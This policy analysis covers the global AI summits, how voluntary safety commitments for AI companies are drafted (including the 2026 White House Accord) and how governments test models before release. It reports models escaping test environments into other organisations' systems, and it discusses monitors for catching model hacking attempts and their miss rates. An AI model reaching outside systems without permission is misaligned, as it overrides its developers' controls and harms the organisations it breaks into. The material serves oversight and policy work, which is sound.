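Civil society groups have found it harder to get invited. Before Bletchley, more than a hundred organisations, including trade unions and digital rights groups, signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity because it included companies but mostly excluded the workers and communities AI affects. The host argues that ministers and company heads speak more freely in a small meeting. That matters much more for discussing an unreleased model's weaknesses than for discussing a public declaration. Including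 outside groups is also one of the few checks on a host that has become too sympathetic to the companies, as Ayres and Braithwaite argued about regulators.

India's summit admitted far more people, 300,000 by Brookings' figure. But on the day the leaders met, the organisers closed the venue to the public. Company heads had a roundtable with government leaders that evening, and a critic writing in Tech Policy Press complained that labour leaders and human rights defenders had no equivalent. Attendance figures are therefore a poor guide to who had influence.

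A host can invite only the few companies that build the most capable models, and they may agree on something demanding. Inviting a larger and more international group leaves fewer rivals outside the agreement. Seoul's sixteen signatories included firms from the US, Europe, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, but not DeepSeek, which soon became China's best-known developer.

### How broad an agenda

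The summits' titles broadly reflect how the agenda has changed. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit". South Korea added innovation and inclusion to safety, France called its event the "AI Action Summit" and India chose "AI Impact Summit". Brookings concluded that the Delhi meeting was "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" and that adoption and development had replaced safety as the organising theme.

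Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, spoke as head of the US delegation and director of the White House's science policy office. He called the summits' move from safety to action to impact "clearly a positive development", though he doubted it was much more than cosmetic. In his view, a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

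Most governments wanted a wider agenda. Few countries have a company that builds frontier models, so most ministers have little to do at a meeting about controlling such models. They worry more that AI will arrive late, cost too much or work badly in their languages. Brookings attributes the change of focus to this fear of exclusion. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute argued in NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that the world gains when people stop treating AI purely as a contest between the US and China, and he credited India with rejecting that view.

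The broad agenda has a serious defence. Countries without frontier developers still buy AI products, host data centres and vote at the United Nations, and a government that has never attended a summit is unlikely to cooperate in an emergency. The number of countries attending also rose from 28 at Bletchley to more than 100 in Delhi.

The extra countries have little influence over how a handful of companies develop their models. If the host must leave frontier safety out of the summit text to get them to attend, it has given up the subject in exchange for a large audience. Safety still had a minor place at the Delhi summit. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, presented its findings, and several panels discussed how to test models whose abilities have outgrown the available benchmarks, but none of this required governments to do anything.

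A summit host can run separate tracks for different groups so that one government's refusal to sign does not block the other agreements. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a general declaration, a larger group of ministers issued a separate statement, companies made commitments, and a smaller set of governments agreed to link their testing bodies. China refused to sign the ministers' statement, but the other agreements went ahead.

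### The document

The Paris and Delhi summits, held a year apart, are the best test of what gets a government to sign a summit statement. In Paris, the US and Britain both refused to sign the final statement, which France had written, for nearly opposite reasons. The text was too close to regulation for the US. Vice President Vance used his speech to attack excessive regulation and said the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address the harder questions about national security.

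Both governments signed the declaration in Delhi. American policy had not softened, since Kratsios told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings thinks the endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. It may equally show how little the declaration required. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". One of the summit's seven working groups had dealt with "safe and trusted AI", but the matching part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI".

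The wording is just as cautious and creates no commitments that anyone could break. Governments "take note of" a charter on access to AI, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on training workers. They "recognize" the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, but don't settle who will run it or when it should be ready.

A loose text still has some value, because diplomats can quote it in later negotiations and signing it makes it slightly awkward for a government to skip the next summit. Governments could also join after the event. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported endorsements from 89 countries and the EU a few days after the summit closed, and the official list has since reached 90. A specific text will attract fewer signatures but gives officials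 something to follow up.

If reaching agreement would weaken the text too much, the host can instead publish a chair's statement, which records what the meeting discussed and needs no signatures. Britain did this for the talks on testing on the second day of the Bletchley summit. No single government can veto a chair's statement, though delegations can disown it more easily than an agreed text.

Companies can sign separate commitments, as they did in Seoul. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes two company commitments from Delhi, to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models better in under-represented languages and cultures. Both are worthwhile but modest, since neither limits what a company may build or release. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, said "That there were any commitments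 at all is a good sign," and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

### Preparatory diplomacy

Officials settle most of a summit before anyone arrives. They circulate a draft, find out which phrases each government will not accept, and decide what to trade. Britain announced its summit in June 2023 and did this work in about five months. It put two people in charge, the technology investor Matt Clifford and the senior official Jonathan Black, who between them could talk to companies and foreign ministries.

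Switzerland, which hosts the next summit, is taking much longer to prepare. In January 2026, seventeen months ahead, the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced that the government intended to host, following preparations with India, the previous host. A long run-up lets smaller countries and outside groups contribute, and gives officials time to find out who is likely to refuse. It also gives every ministry and sponsor time to add a topic. A short run-up keeps the agenda narrow, partly because nobody has time to widen it, but the host may not learn of an objection until the last day.

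Working with the previous host preserves contacts and drafts, but it does not keep the summits on the same subject. India had co-chaired the Paris summit, and Britain had co-hosted the one in Seoul only nine months before it refused to sign the Paris declaration.

### Who follows up

Rotating the host spreads the cost of the summits and gives more countries a stake in the series, but it leaves nobody responsible for following up a year later on the last set of promises. The parts of the series that lasted did so because someone specific had the job of continuing them.

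The clearest case is the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence that governments agreed to support at Bletchley. Bengio chairs the review, and its secretariat is in Britain's AISI. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 before Paris, and the second on 3 February 2026 before Delhi. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026).

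The report summarises what researchers know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways of managing them. It makes no policy recommendations. An advisory panel from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) gives "technical feedback only", according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a shorter paper on technical safeguards issued between the yearly editions. This technical focus helps governments that disagree about regulation support the same account of the facts, but it also makes the report easy to praise and ignore. The 2026 edition found that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected and that methods for managing the risks were getting better but remained insufficient. Governments responded in Delhi with a declaration that did not mention safety.

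The US backed the first edition but declined to back the second, so the document meant to give everyone a common starting point no longer has the support of the government with the most influence over the leading companies. The American absence does not change the science, and experts can still read American companies' published research.

The Seoul summit's lasting result was the international network of AI safety institutes. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent there to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the network's ten founding members first met in San Francisco that November. The members compare methods and run joint tests because two institutes can get different results from the same model just by phrasing their questions differently or giving it different tools. In a joint exercise in 2025, they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision,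 for leaks of private information, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses.

In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from this title too. Britain became its coordinator, although Brookings wrote in March 2026 that the American centre still convenes it. The network is a partnership of technical bodies. It can help an institute run better tests but gives the institute no right of access to a model.

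Governments can also keep an initiative going by handing it to an organisation that already has staff, as they did with the reporting scheme launched in Paris. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers as part of the Hiroshima process. The OECD now runs the scheme, in which developers disclose how they follow the code. Brookings, whose researchers have assessed the companies' answers, reports that a second version is in preparation. Disclosure is a modest request, but the scheme could continue even if the next summit's host had little interest in it.

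### China's own convening

China attends other countries' AI summits and also runs its own. The main one is the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a yearly trade fair that has added high-level talks on governance. In October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology, particularly with developing countries.

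That offer competes directly with the American one. In Delhi, Kratsios announced finance, volunteer engineers and other help for countries that import American AI. Both governments are seeking customers as well as partners, and neither programme requires a safety commitment for access.

China also convenes its companies at home. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments that seventeen firms, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance. The firms promised to assess models for safety before release and keep testing them afterwards. An updated version, presented at the World AI Conference in July 2025, also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

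A Chinese company has more reason than an American one to take such a request seriously. Since August 2023, providers of many public-facing AI services in China have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. As Zhang and colleagues point out, these rules were written mainly for content and information security, not for catastrophic risks, so the voluntary commitments address risks that the law does not. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

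One drawback of having a second convener is that companies in the two countries are making similar promises to different governments, and nobody has the job of comparing them. But a rival forum also lets Chinese officials and researchers discuss loss of control over AI on their own terms, without appearing to follow an American or British lead. A host elsewhere that wants China's help would probably do better to send experts to the Shanghai conference than to treat it as a threat.

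### Signs of a failing summit

Safety usually loses its place on a summit agenda gradually. It becomes one of several working groups, then only a heading, and eventually just a word used to describe other topics. Organisers can spot this months ahead by checking how much of the leaders' time the draft programme gives to safety, and whether security ministers are coming or only trade and technology ministers.

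The simplest way to check a draft declaration is to write beside each promise who is responsible for it and when it is due. Most of the New Delhi text gives neither. Bletchley's declaration was not much better drafted, and that summit's success came from the scientific report and Britain's willingness to pay for its own testing institute. Whether a summit achieved what its host set out to do is a separate and harder question, but it will be difficult to assess whether a promise was kept if no one was responsible for it.

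Using a summit to promote the host country is the most forgivable failing, because governments need some reward for hosting. Britain picked the site where its wartime codebreakers had worked, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, finished the second day by interviewing Elon Musk on stage. Macron used Paris to promote €109 billion of planned AI investment in France. In 24 hours, India collected 250,946 pledges to use AI responsibly, against a target of 5,000, and set a Guinness World Record. Promotion becomes a problem when it replaces results. If the closing press release leads with investment figures or attendance, the host probably had little else to report.

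### Geneva 2027 and the UN

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office OFCOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety has returned to the official wording, but it refers to the use of AI, whereas most of the Bletchley agenda was about how companies develop it.

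The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to direct the preparations. The Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out sponsor influence over the agenda or the political results. It refers to partnerships and initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit" but does not commit the host to a particular text or a body to carry it out.

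ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), which gathered views for Switzerland's 2027 summit in Geneva, found clear frustration with meetings whose participants agree on principles and never apply them. Swiss officials told more than 65 participants in an online meeting that they were working on how to make the summit inclusive, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. The United Arab Emirates will host the next summit in the series in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

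By then the summits will have a competitor with a wider membership. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The UN also has a scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel covers economics, human rights and culture as well as safety, so its work overlaps with the summit series' report but does not replace it. The panel's main worry, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), is that conclusive evidence may arrive only after governments have lost the chance to use it.

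Unlike the summits, the UN has permanent staff and can claim to speak for nearly every country. But it moves slowly, and the American government is hostile to it. Kratsios singled out the Global Dialogue as a forum that maintains "a general atmosphere of fear". In November 2026 the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, nonetheless urged governments to establish AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Geneva is the only summit in the series due within that year.

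## Writing voluntary safety commitments for companies

Whoever drafts voluntary commitments for companies, like those companies agreed to in Seoul, has to settle who signs, which models the commitments cover, what the companies will do, what evidence will show that they did it, by what date, who receives the evidence, and what happens if a company breaks its word. Leaving any of these unspecified makes the text easier to sign, because each company can fill the gap to suit itself, but it also makes a broken commitment harder to spot.

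Governments have obtained three main sets of voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. The Biden White House announced eight commitments in July 2023 and extended them to more companies that September. Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

### Who writes the draft

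Officials negotiated the 2023 commitments with the companies, and the British and South Korean governments led the work on the Seoul text, but the Accord began with a company. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had around the time of a state dinner for President Xi the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he was speaking with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support among the other guests. Administration officials also helped shape the text before the White House lunch where the executives agreed it.

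A company's draft is practical, and rivals may accept it quickly. This one went from an idea to six signatures in about a week. But a company is unlikely to propose anything it would find burdensome, so officials need to decide what they would refuse before they start from its draft. There is little public sign that the White House did so.

The Accord is also known as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, gives that as the signed document's title, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discussed it under that title two weeks later. Both names refer to the same document, since the agency's report describes the same signatures, date and four layers of controls.

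### Who signs

Seven companies signed the White House AI safety accord in July 2023. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists eight more that signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Seoul text had sixteen signatories at first and later had twenty.

Six companies signed the Accord. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Stan reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Both companies had signed earlier commitments, in July 2023 and at Seoul. Their absence from the Accord matters more than a small laboratory's would, because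 they build their own models and also rent out the computing that other developers use to run theirs.

Every company that signed the Accord had already made safety commitments to a government. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did so in July 2023, Nvidia in September 2023 and xAI at the Seoul summit. Trump also signed the Accord, but its four layers impose duties only on the companies.

Companies also change after they sign. Inflection, one of the original seven, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft within a year and stopped competing at the frontier. Musk signed the Accord for xAI, which had already become part of SpaceX, and the White House now lists the company as SpaceX. To deal with such changes, a drafter can name the legal entity and add that the promise passes to whoever takes over its models. Approval by the company's board would also help, since the executive who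 signed may leave.

### Which models the promise covers

The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed the baseline, so that the commitments that mentioned particular models applied to those more powerful than the signing company's own best.

Suppose the industry's best model scores 80 on a common test, and a smaller company's best scores 60. The smaller company then builds a model that scores 70. Under the July wording it has promised nothing about that model, but under the September wording it has to test it, even though customers can already buy a stronger one elsewhere. The July baseline tracks new dangers more closely, but it would have required little of most of the companies that joined in September.

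Both versions leave out models that only match the previous best, and old models that become more dangerous when the company connects them to new tools. The Seoul definition is slightly wider because it covers general-purpose models that match the most advanced ones, as well as those that exceed them. The Accord refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", but its reported wording includes no test for which models count. That phrase also fits Nvidia less well than the other signatories, because Nvidia mainly sells chips.

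If a commitment borrowed the category of "covered frontier model" from Executive Order 14409, the public could not tell whether it applied to a particular model, because the threshold is classified. The amount of computing used in training is easier to check. Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup>. But these thresholds become outdated as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing. A simpler rule would cover every model a company markets as its most capable, plus any more capable model its staff use internally.

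Internal use matters because a model can do damage before its developer releases it. The 2023 testing promise concerned what companies do before release. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also reported testing incidents. A company could have kept a promise about release and still had all of these incidents.

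The Accord improves on this by requiring controls "during training and deployment". But these incidents happened during evaluation, and a company's lawyer might argue that evaluation falls between the two and so isn't covered. Requiring controls "from the start of training until the company retires the model" would remove the doubt.

### What the companies promise to do

The Seoul signatories repeated nearly all of the 2023 commitments as "best practices" and added new ones about severe risks. The Accord includes far fewer of the 2023 commitments. In the table, *model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of it, and *red-teaming* means trying to make a model do harm.

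| White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test systems before release, partly with independent experts | Internal and external red-teaming, plus risk assessment throughout a model's life | Internal monitoring of models; an external auditor checks the controls |
| Share information on risks with industry, governments, civil society and academics | Work towards sharing information | Regular meetings between the companies to set standards |
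| Protect unreleased model weights | Kept | Nothing specific |
| Help outsiders find and report weaknesses | Kept | Nothing specific |
| Let users know when AI made the content | Kept, for sound and images | Nothing specific |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and suitable uses | Kept, plus a published safety framework | Nothing specific |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | Kept | Nothing specific |
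| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | Kept | Nothing specific |

Some of the 2023 commitments are much easier to fail than others. A company that doesn't publish a report on a new model has clearly broken its commitment to do so, but a company that promised to "prioritise" research might keep that promise with one paper a year. The companies already wanted to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, so their promise to do so probably belongs in a speech rather than a list of commitments.

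The most demanding promise in any of these texts came from Seoul. Each signatory agreed to write a safety framework, its published rules for which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company will stay below them. If the company cannot stay below them, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. This promise could stop a release, which nothing in the 2023 list could do. Its weakness is that the company chooses the thresholds and judges whether its own model has crossed them, although it is meant to take input from governments "as appropriate".

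Under the Accord, companies promise to set up an organisation for checking safety, in four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models (roughly, whether they behave as their developers want), especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
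3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that repairs happen.

This resembles the way listed American companies check their accounts. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers have had to assess their own financial controls, most larger companies have needed an outside auditor's opinion on those controls, and independent directors have overseen the auditor. But in accounting, outside bodies also write the standards, a public board inspects the audit firms, and executives who certify false accounts can go to prison. The Accord has a similar internal structure but none of these external checks.

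The commitment's weakest phrase is probably "operating as intended", the test that both the internal team and the auditor apply, because the company decides what it intends. If it designs a monitor to catch 60 percent of a model's hacking attempts and the monitor does so, the control is operating as intended even though the other 40 percent succeed. The ban on unintended hacking is firmer because a break-in is a specific event with an identifiable date and victim.

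### What evidence shows it

The 2023 White House commitments produced evidence mainly through public reports on each model's abilities and limits. For other promises, such as protecting model weights, White House officials did not specify what would show that a company had kept them. When Wang and colleagues later scored the companies, they had to rely on what each had chosen to make public.

Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks to show how they had met the commitments. They may change their approach later but must publicly explain the change and their reasons. A company can still weaken its framework, but readers can compare the versions and ask why. The clause would be stronger if it also required companies to keep old versions online and give notice of changes, so that critics could object before the changes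 took effect.

A framework describes what a company plans to do but doesn't show whether the company did it. The Seoul companies also promised to be open about how they carry out their plans, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. Some such exception is necessary because a full account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. But each company decides for itself when the exception applies, and readers cannot see how much it has withheld.

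Under the Accord, the evidence consists of internal and external reports to the board committee. These reports could be more informative than anything the earlier commitments produced, because an auditor inside the company can see logs and test results that never appear in public documents. The Accord's reported text does not require anyone to publish the reports.

### By what date

The companies undertook the 2023 commitments "immediately" and said they intended to keep them until regulations on much the same issues came into force. But the text set no deadlines for individual actions, so a company still developing a watermark three years later could say it was keeping its commitment.

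The companies that made commitments in Seoul had about nine months to produce their frameworks, which were due by the next summit, in France. Tying a deadline to a summit gives ministers and journalists an occasion to ask for the frameworks. This works less well if the next host has lost interest, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute thought the change of tone in Paris cast doubt on the future of the Seoul goals.

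The Accord had no dates when the companies signed it. They later agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the dates on 3 December 2026, in a post from one of its X accounts. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them:

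| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and aim to convene independent directors to check compliance |

The dates are an improvement because anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name on 1 January 2027. However, they mostly cover preparations. The companies must announce a timeline for their technical controls by the end of December, so the public does not yet know when the controls are due. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

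The deadlines are also in an awkward order. A company hires its auditor a month before it has to have standards for the auditor to check against. The board committee is due to review compliance by the day those standards are due, when it will probably have no audit to read. Since the companies only "aim" to hold that meeting, a company that postpones it until summer has not clearly broken its commitment.

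### Who receives the evidence

The Seoul text is the most thorough of the three on who receives what information. Companies give the public a general account, and they give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details that would be unsafe to publish. The companies that made commitments in 2023 promised public reports and said they would share information with governments and researchers, but they did not name an office to receive it or a form of report.

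Under the Accord, auditors' reports go to the board. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, which no testing institute can do, so a board committee that takes its job seriously could have more influence than an outside reader. But directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, and many people a dangerous model could hurt own no shares. Rugaber and colleagues reported that when the executives signed, Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. That person will have little to work with unless the companies also agree to share their auditors' reports with them.

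It would be sensible for a commitment to give the full report to an official outside the company and the results, without the dangerous details, to the public. The official needs enough skill to notice a bad report. In the US, this suggests CAISI, which already tests models under voluntary agreements.

### What follows a breach

None of the three texts includes a penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared it to a constitution. Courts can enforce a constitution, but a company that breaks the Accord risks little more than embarrassment, and only if somebody finds out.

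Even without a statute, drafters can include some consequences for breaking a commitment. A company can promise to announce any missed deadline within a few days and explain the reason. It can also agree not to release its next model until it has fixed a failed control. The government can state in advance that if companies miss a target, it will withdraw specific benefits, such as access to public computing, or support a specific bill. These consequences work best when they are automatic, because officials who must decide whether to embarrass a friendly company will often delay.

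Precise wording also makes commitments easier to enforce under existing American consumer law, which forbids companies to deceive their customers. If a company falsely says "We hired this auditor on this date," investigators can disprove it, but a promise of "robust" controls is mostly an opinion. This is one reason company lawyers prefer vague wording.

### The argument over the Accord

Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that the job was done.

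Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks the pact falls well short. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), a commentary for Brookings, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The pact's wording supports this objection, since it lets a company decide which of its models are "frontier", what its controls are meant to achieve, and how much its auditor may see. Wheeler had made the underlying point, "Power does not regulate itself", about an earlier document from the administration in *The empty national AI policy framework*.

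Wheeler's criticism leaves room for companies to propose standards. In July, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) had urged G7 leaders to accept AI executives' offer to write common standards, provided that governments and civil society took part and someone could enforce the standards. Google and Meta, which signed the Accord, donate to Brookings, as does Amazon, so the criticism at least does not favor the institution's funders.

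Londono (2026), in Cato's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the text as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and calls it "in many ways a positive step", but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. There is a reasonable case for this view, because the companies agreed within days on a structure that Congress might have argued over for years, and they can revise it as models change. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the Accord's intention balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

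Wheeler and Londono agree that the Accord is incomplete, but they disagree about whether companies will complete it on their own. The December deadlines are some evidence for Londono's view, since the companies added dates that were missing from the September text, though only after meeting a government task force. The chemical industry's experience supports Wheeler, because Responsible Care also added outside checks later, and researchers found no detectable improvement from them. On balance, Wheeler's case is stronger, because the companies have so far added only dates for setting up the Accord's mechanisms, and they still decide for themselves what those mechanisms have to achieve.

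### Rewriting the external auditor clause

A few extra sentences could make the Accord's external auditor clause much stronger. Each company promises to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A company could pay a consultancy to spend two weeks interviewing its staff about one model and write a private memo, then fairly claim to have kept the promise. Nobody outside the company could show otherwise.

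A version that an outsider could check might read as follows. The dates for hiring an auditor and setting standards match those the companies have already accepted, and the other dates are suggestions.

1. By 31 December 2026, the company will publish its auditor's name, the length of the contract and all payments it makes to the auditor, including payments for other work.
2. The audit will cover every model that the company markets as its most capable and any stronger model that its staff use, from the start of training.
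3. By 31 January 2027, the company will publish a numbered list of its controls. Each will have a measurable target and a minimum number of trials.
4. The company will give the auditor the same access to models, records and staff as its internal checking team has. The auditor will list every request that the company refuses.
5. By 30 April 2027, and every six months after that, the auditor will report on each control as "met", "missed" or "not tested".
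6. The auditor will send the full report to the board committee and CAISSI on the same day. Within 30 days it will publish the result for every control. It may leave out details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but will state how many it has left out.
7. If a control misses its target, the company will not release a stronger model until the auditor has retested the control and found that it meets the target. If the company misses any date above, CAISSI will publish that fact within five working days.

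Suppose control 12 on one company's list is a monitor that watches for models trying to reach outside systems, with a target of catching 95 percent of staged attempts. The auditor stages 200 attempts and the monitor catches 170, or 85 percent, so the auditor records that the control missed its target. By 30 May 2027, a journalist with no technical training can read that control 12 failed and that the company has promised to hold back its next stronger model. If the company releases one anyway, it has visibly broken that promise.

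The minimum number of trials matters because a low catch rate in a small test could be due to chance. If the auditor had staged only 20 attempts and the monitor had caught 17, the rate would also be 85 percent. But a monitor that truly catches 95 percent of attempts would catch 17 or fewer out of 20 about one time in thirteen, so the company could blame bad luck. With 200 attempts, chance is no longer a believable explanation for a rate that low.

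The rewritten clause still has two weaknesses. First, a company can set itself a low target, such as 60 percent, and meet it, though readers can compare its published list with its rivals' lists. The companies have promised to meet regularly to set standards and could use those meetings to agree on minimum targets, preferably with an official present so that they do not settle on low ones. Second, publishing payments to an auditor does not make the auditor independent. Independence requires rules about who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor.

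Each sentence that makes a commitment more precise also makes companies less willing to sign it. This matters most when the threat of a law is weak, as in Segerson and Miceli's model. Zuckerberg told reporters that the aim was an accord "the whole industry could come to", but Microsoft and Amazon did not join even the loose version.

If officials cannot get a company to accept the whole clause, they should give up the pause on releases before the published results. A promise to pause has little value if nobody outside the company learns that a control has failed. If the company has to publish the failure, customers, investors and legislators will question it about its next model.

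## Arranging government tests of AI models before release

Government testers examine the model itself, whereas the auditors that companies promised to hire under the September 2026 accord will check whether the companies' controls work. Most government testers have no legal right to see the model, so they must first agree with the company on which models they will test, what access they will get and for how long, and what they must keep secret.

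### Choosing which models to test

The simplest rule is to schedule tests around the company's own launches. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in which both companies promised it access to their "major new models", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under this kind of rule, a company can still call an upgrade minor and release it without a test.

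A rule based on a model's abilities matches the danger more closely, but nobody knows whether the rule covers a model until someone tests it. Executive Order 14409 addresses this by letting developers ask the government to check a model during development. A short screening test for every new model, with full testing for those that score high, would probably cause fewer arguments than a definition of which models are covered.

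UK AISI chose to focus its tests on misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards, according to the trade association techUK (2024). It paid particular attention to AI agents because, as its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* explains, a model that can plan and act with some independence has more potential for harm.

### Access, time and secrecy

Testers with the least access use the same public interface as customers. If the model refuses to help them write malicious software, they learn that the safeguards held, but not what the model could have done without them. To measure how much damage the model could do, they need a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Developers frequently give CAISI such versions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers also need the version with full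 safeguards, to find out how hard it would be for a criminal to get past them.

Internal documents about the training data, the safeguards and the company's own test results also help testers check the company's claims and look for problems it missed. Companies are often reluctant to share these documents, since a leak would help competitors and attackers.

Outside testers have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. The length of access matters because some dangerous abilities show up only occasionally, and a criminal with access to the model can keep trying for months. Suppose a model can carry out an attack in 5 percent of attempts. Testers who try ten times will see no success about 60 percent of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60), and may report that the model cannot do it. With 50 attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about 8 percent.

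The company also needs time to respond to the results. If testing takes ten working days, repairs take another ten and retesting takes five, the whole process takes five weeks. A company that hands over its model a month before launch would have to delay the launch or skip the retest.

Companies want to keep their trade secrets and launch plans private, and testers need to keep their test questions secret because a company that knew them could train its model to do well on them. AISI therefore decided to keep the details of its methods confidential and publish only selected results, techUK reported. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret knowledge about weapons or foreign hackers but will be able to publish less of what they find.

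### A joint test of OpenAI's o1

In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested o1, an OpenAI model, before its release on 5 December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both tested its abilities in hacking and in software and AI development, and the American institute also tested it in biology. Each ran its own tests, and they helped each other improve the methods and interpret the results.

For many of the tests, staff turned o1 into an agent. At each step, their software sent the model a description of the task, the available tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and included the result in the next message.

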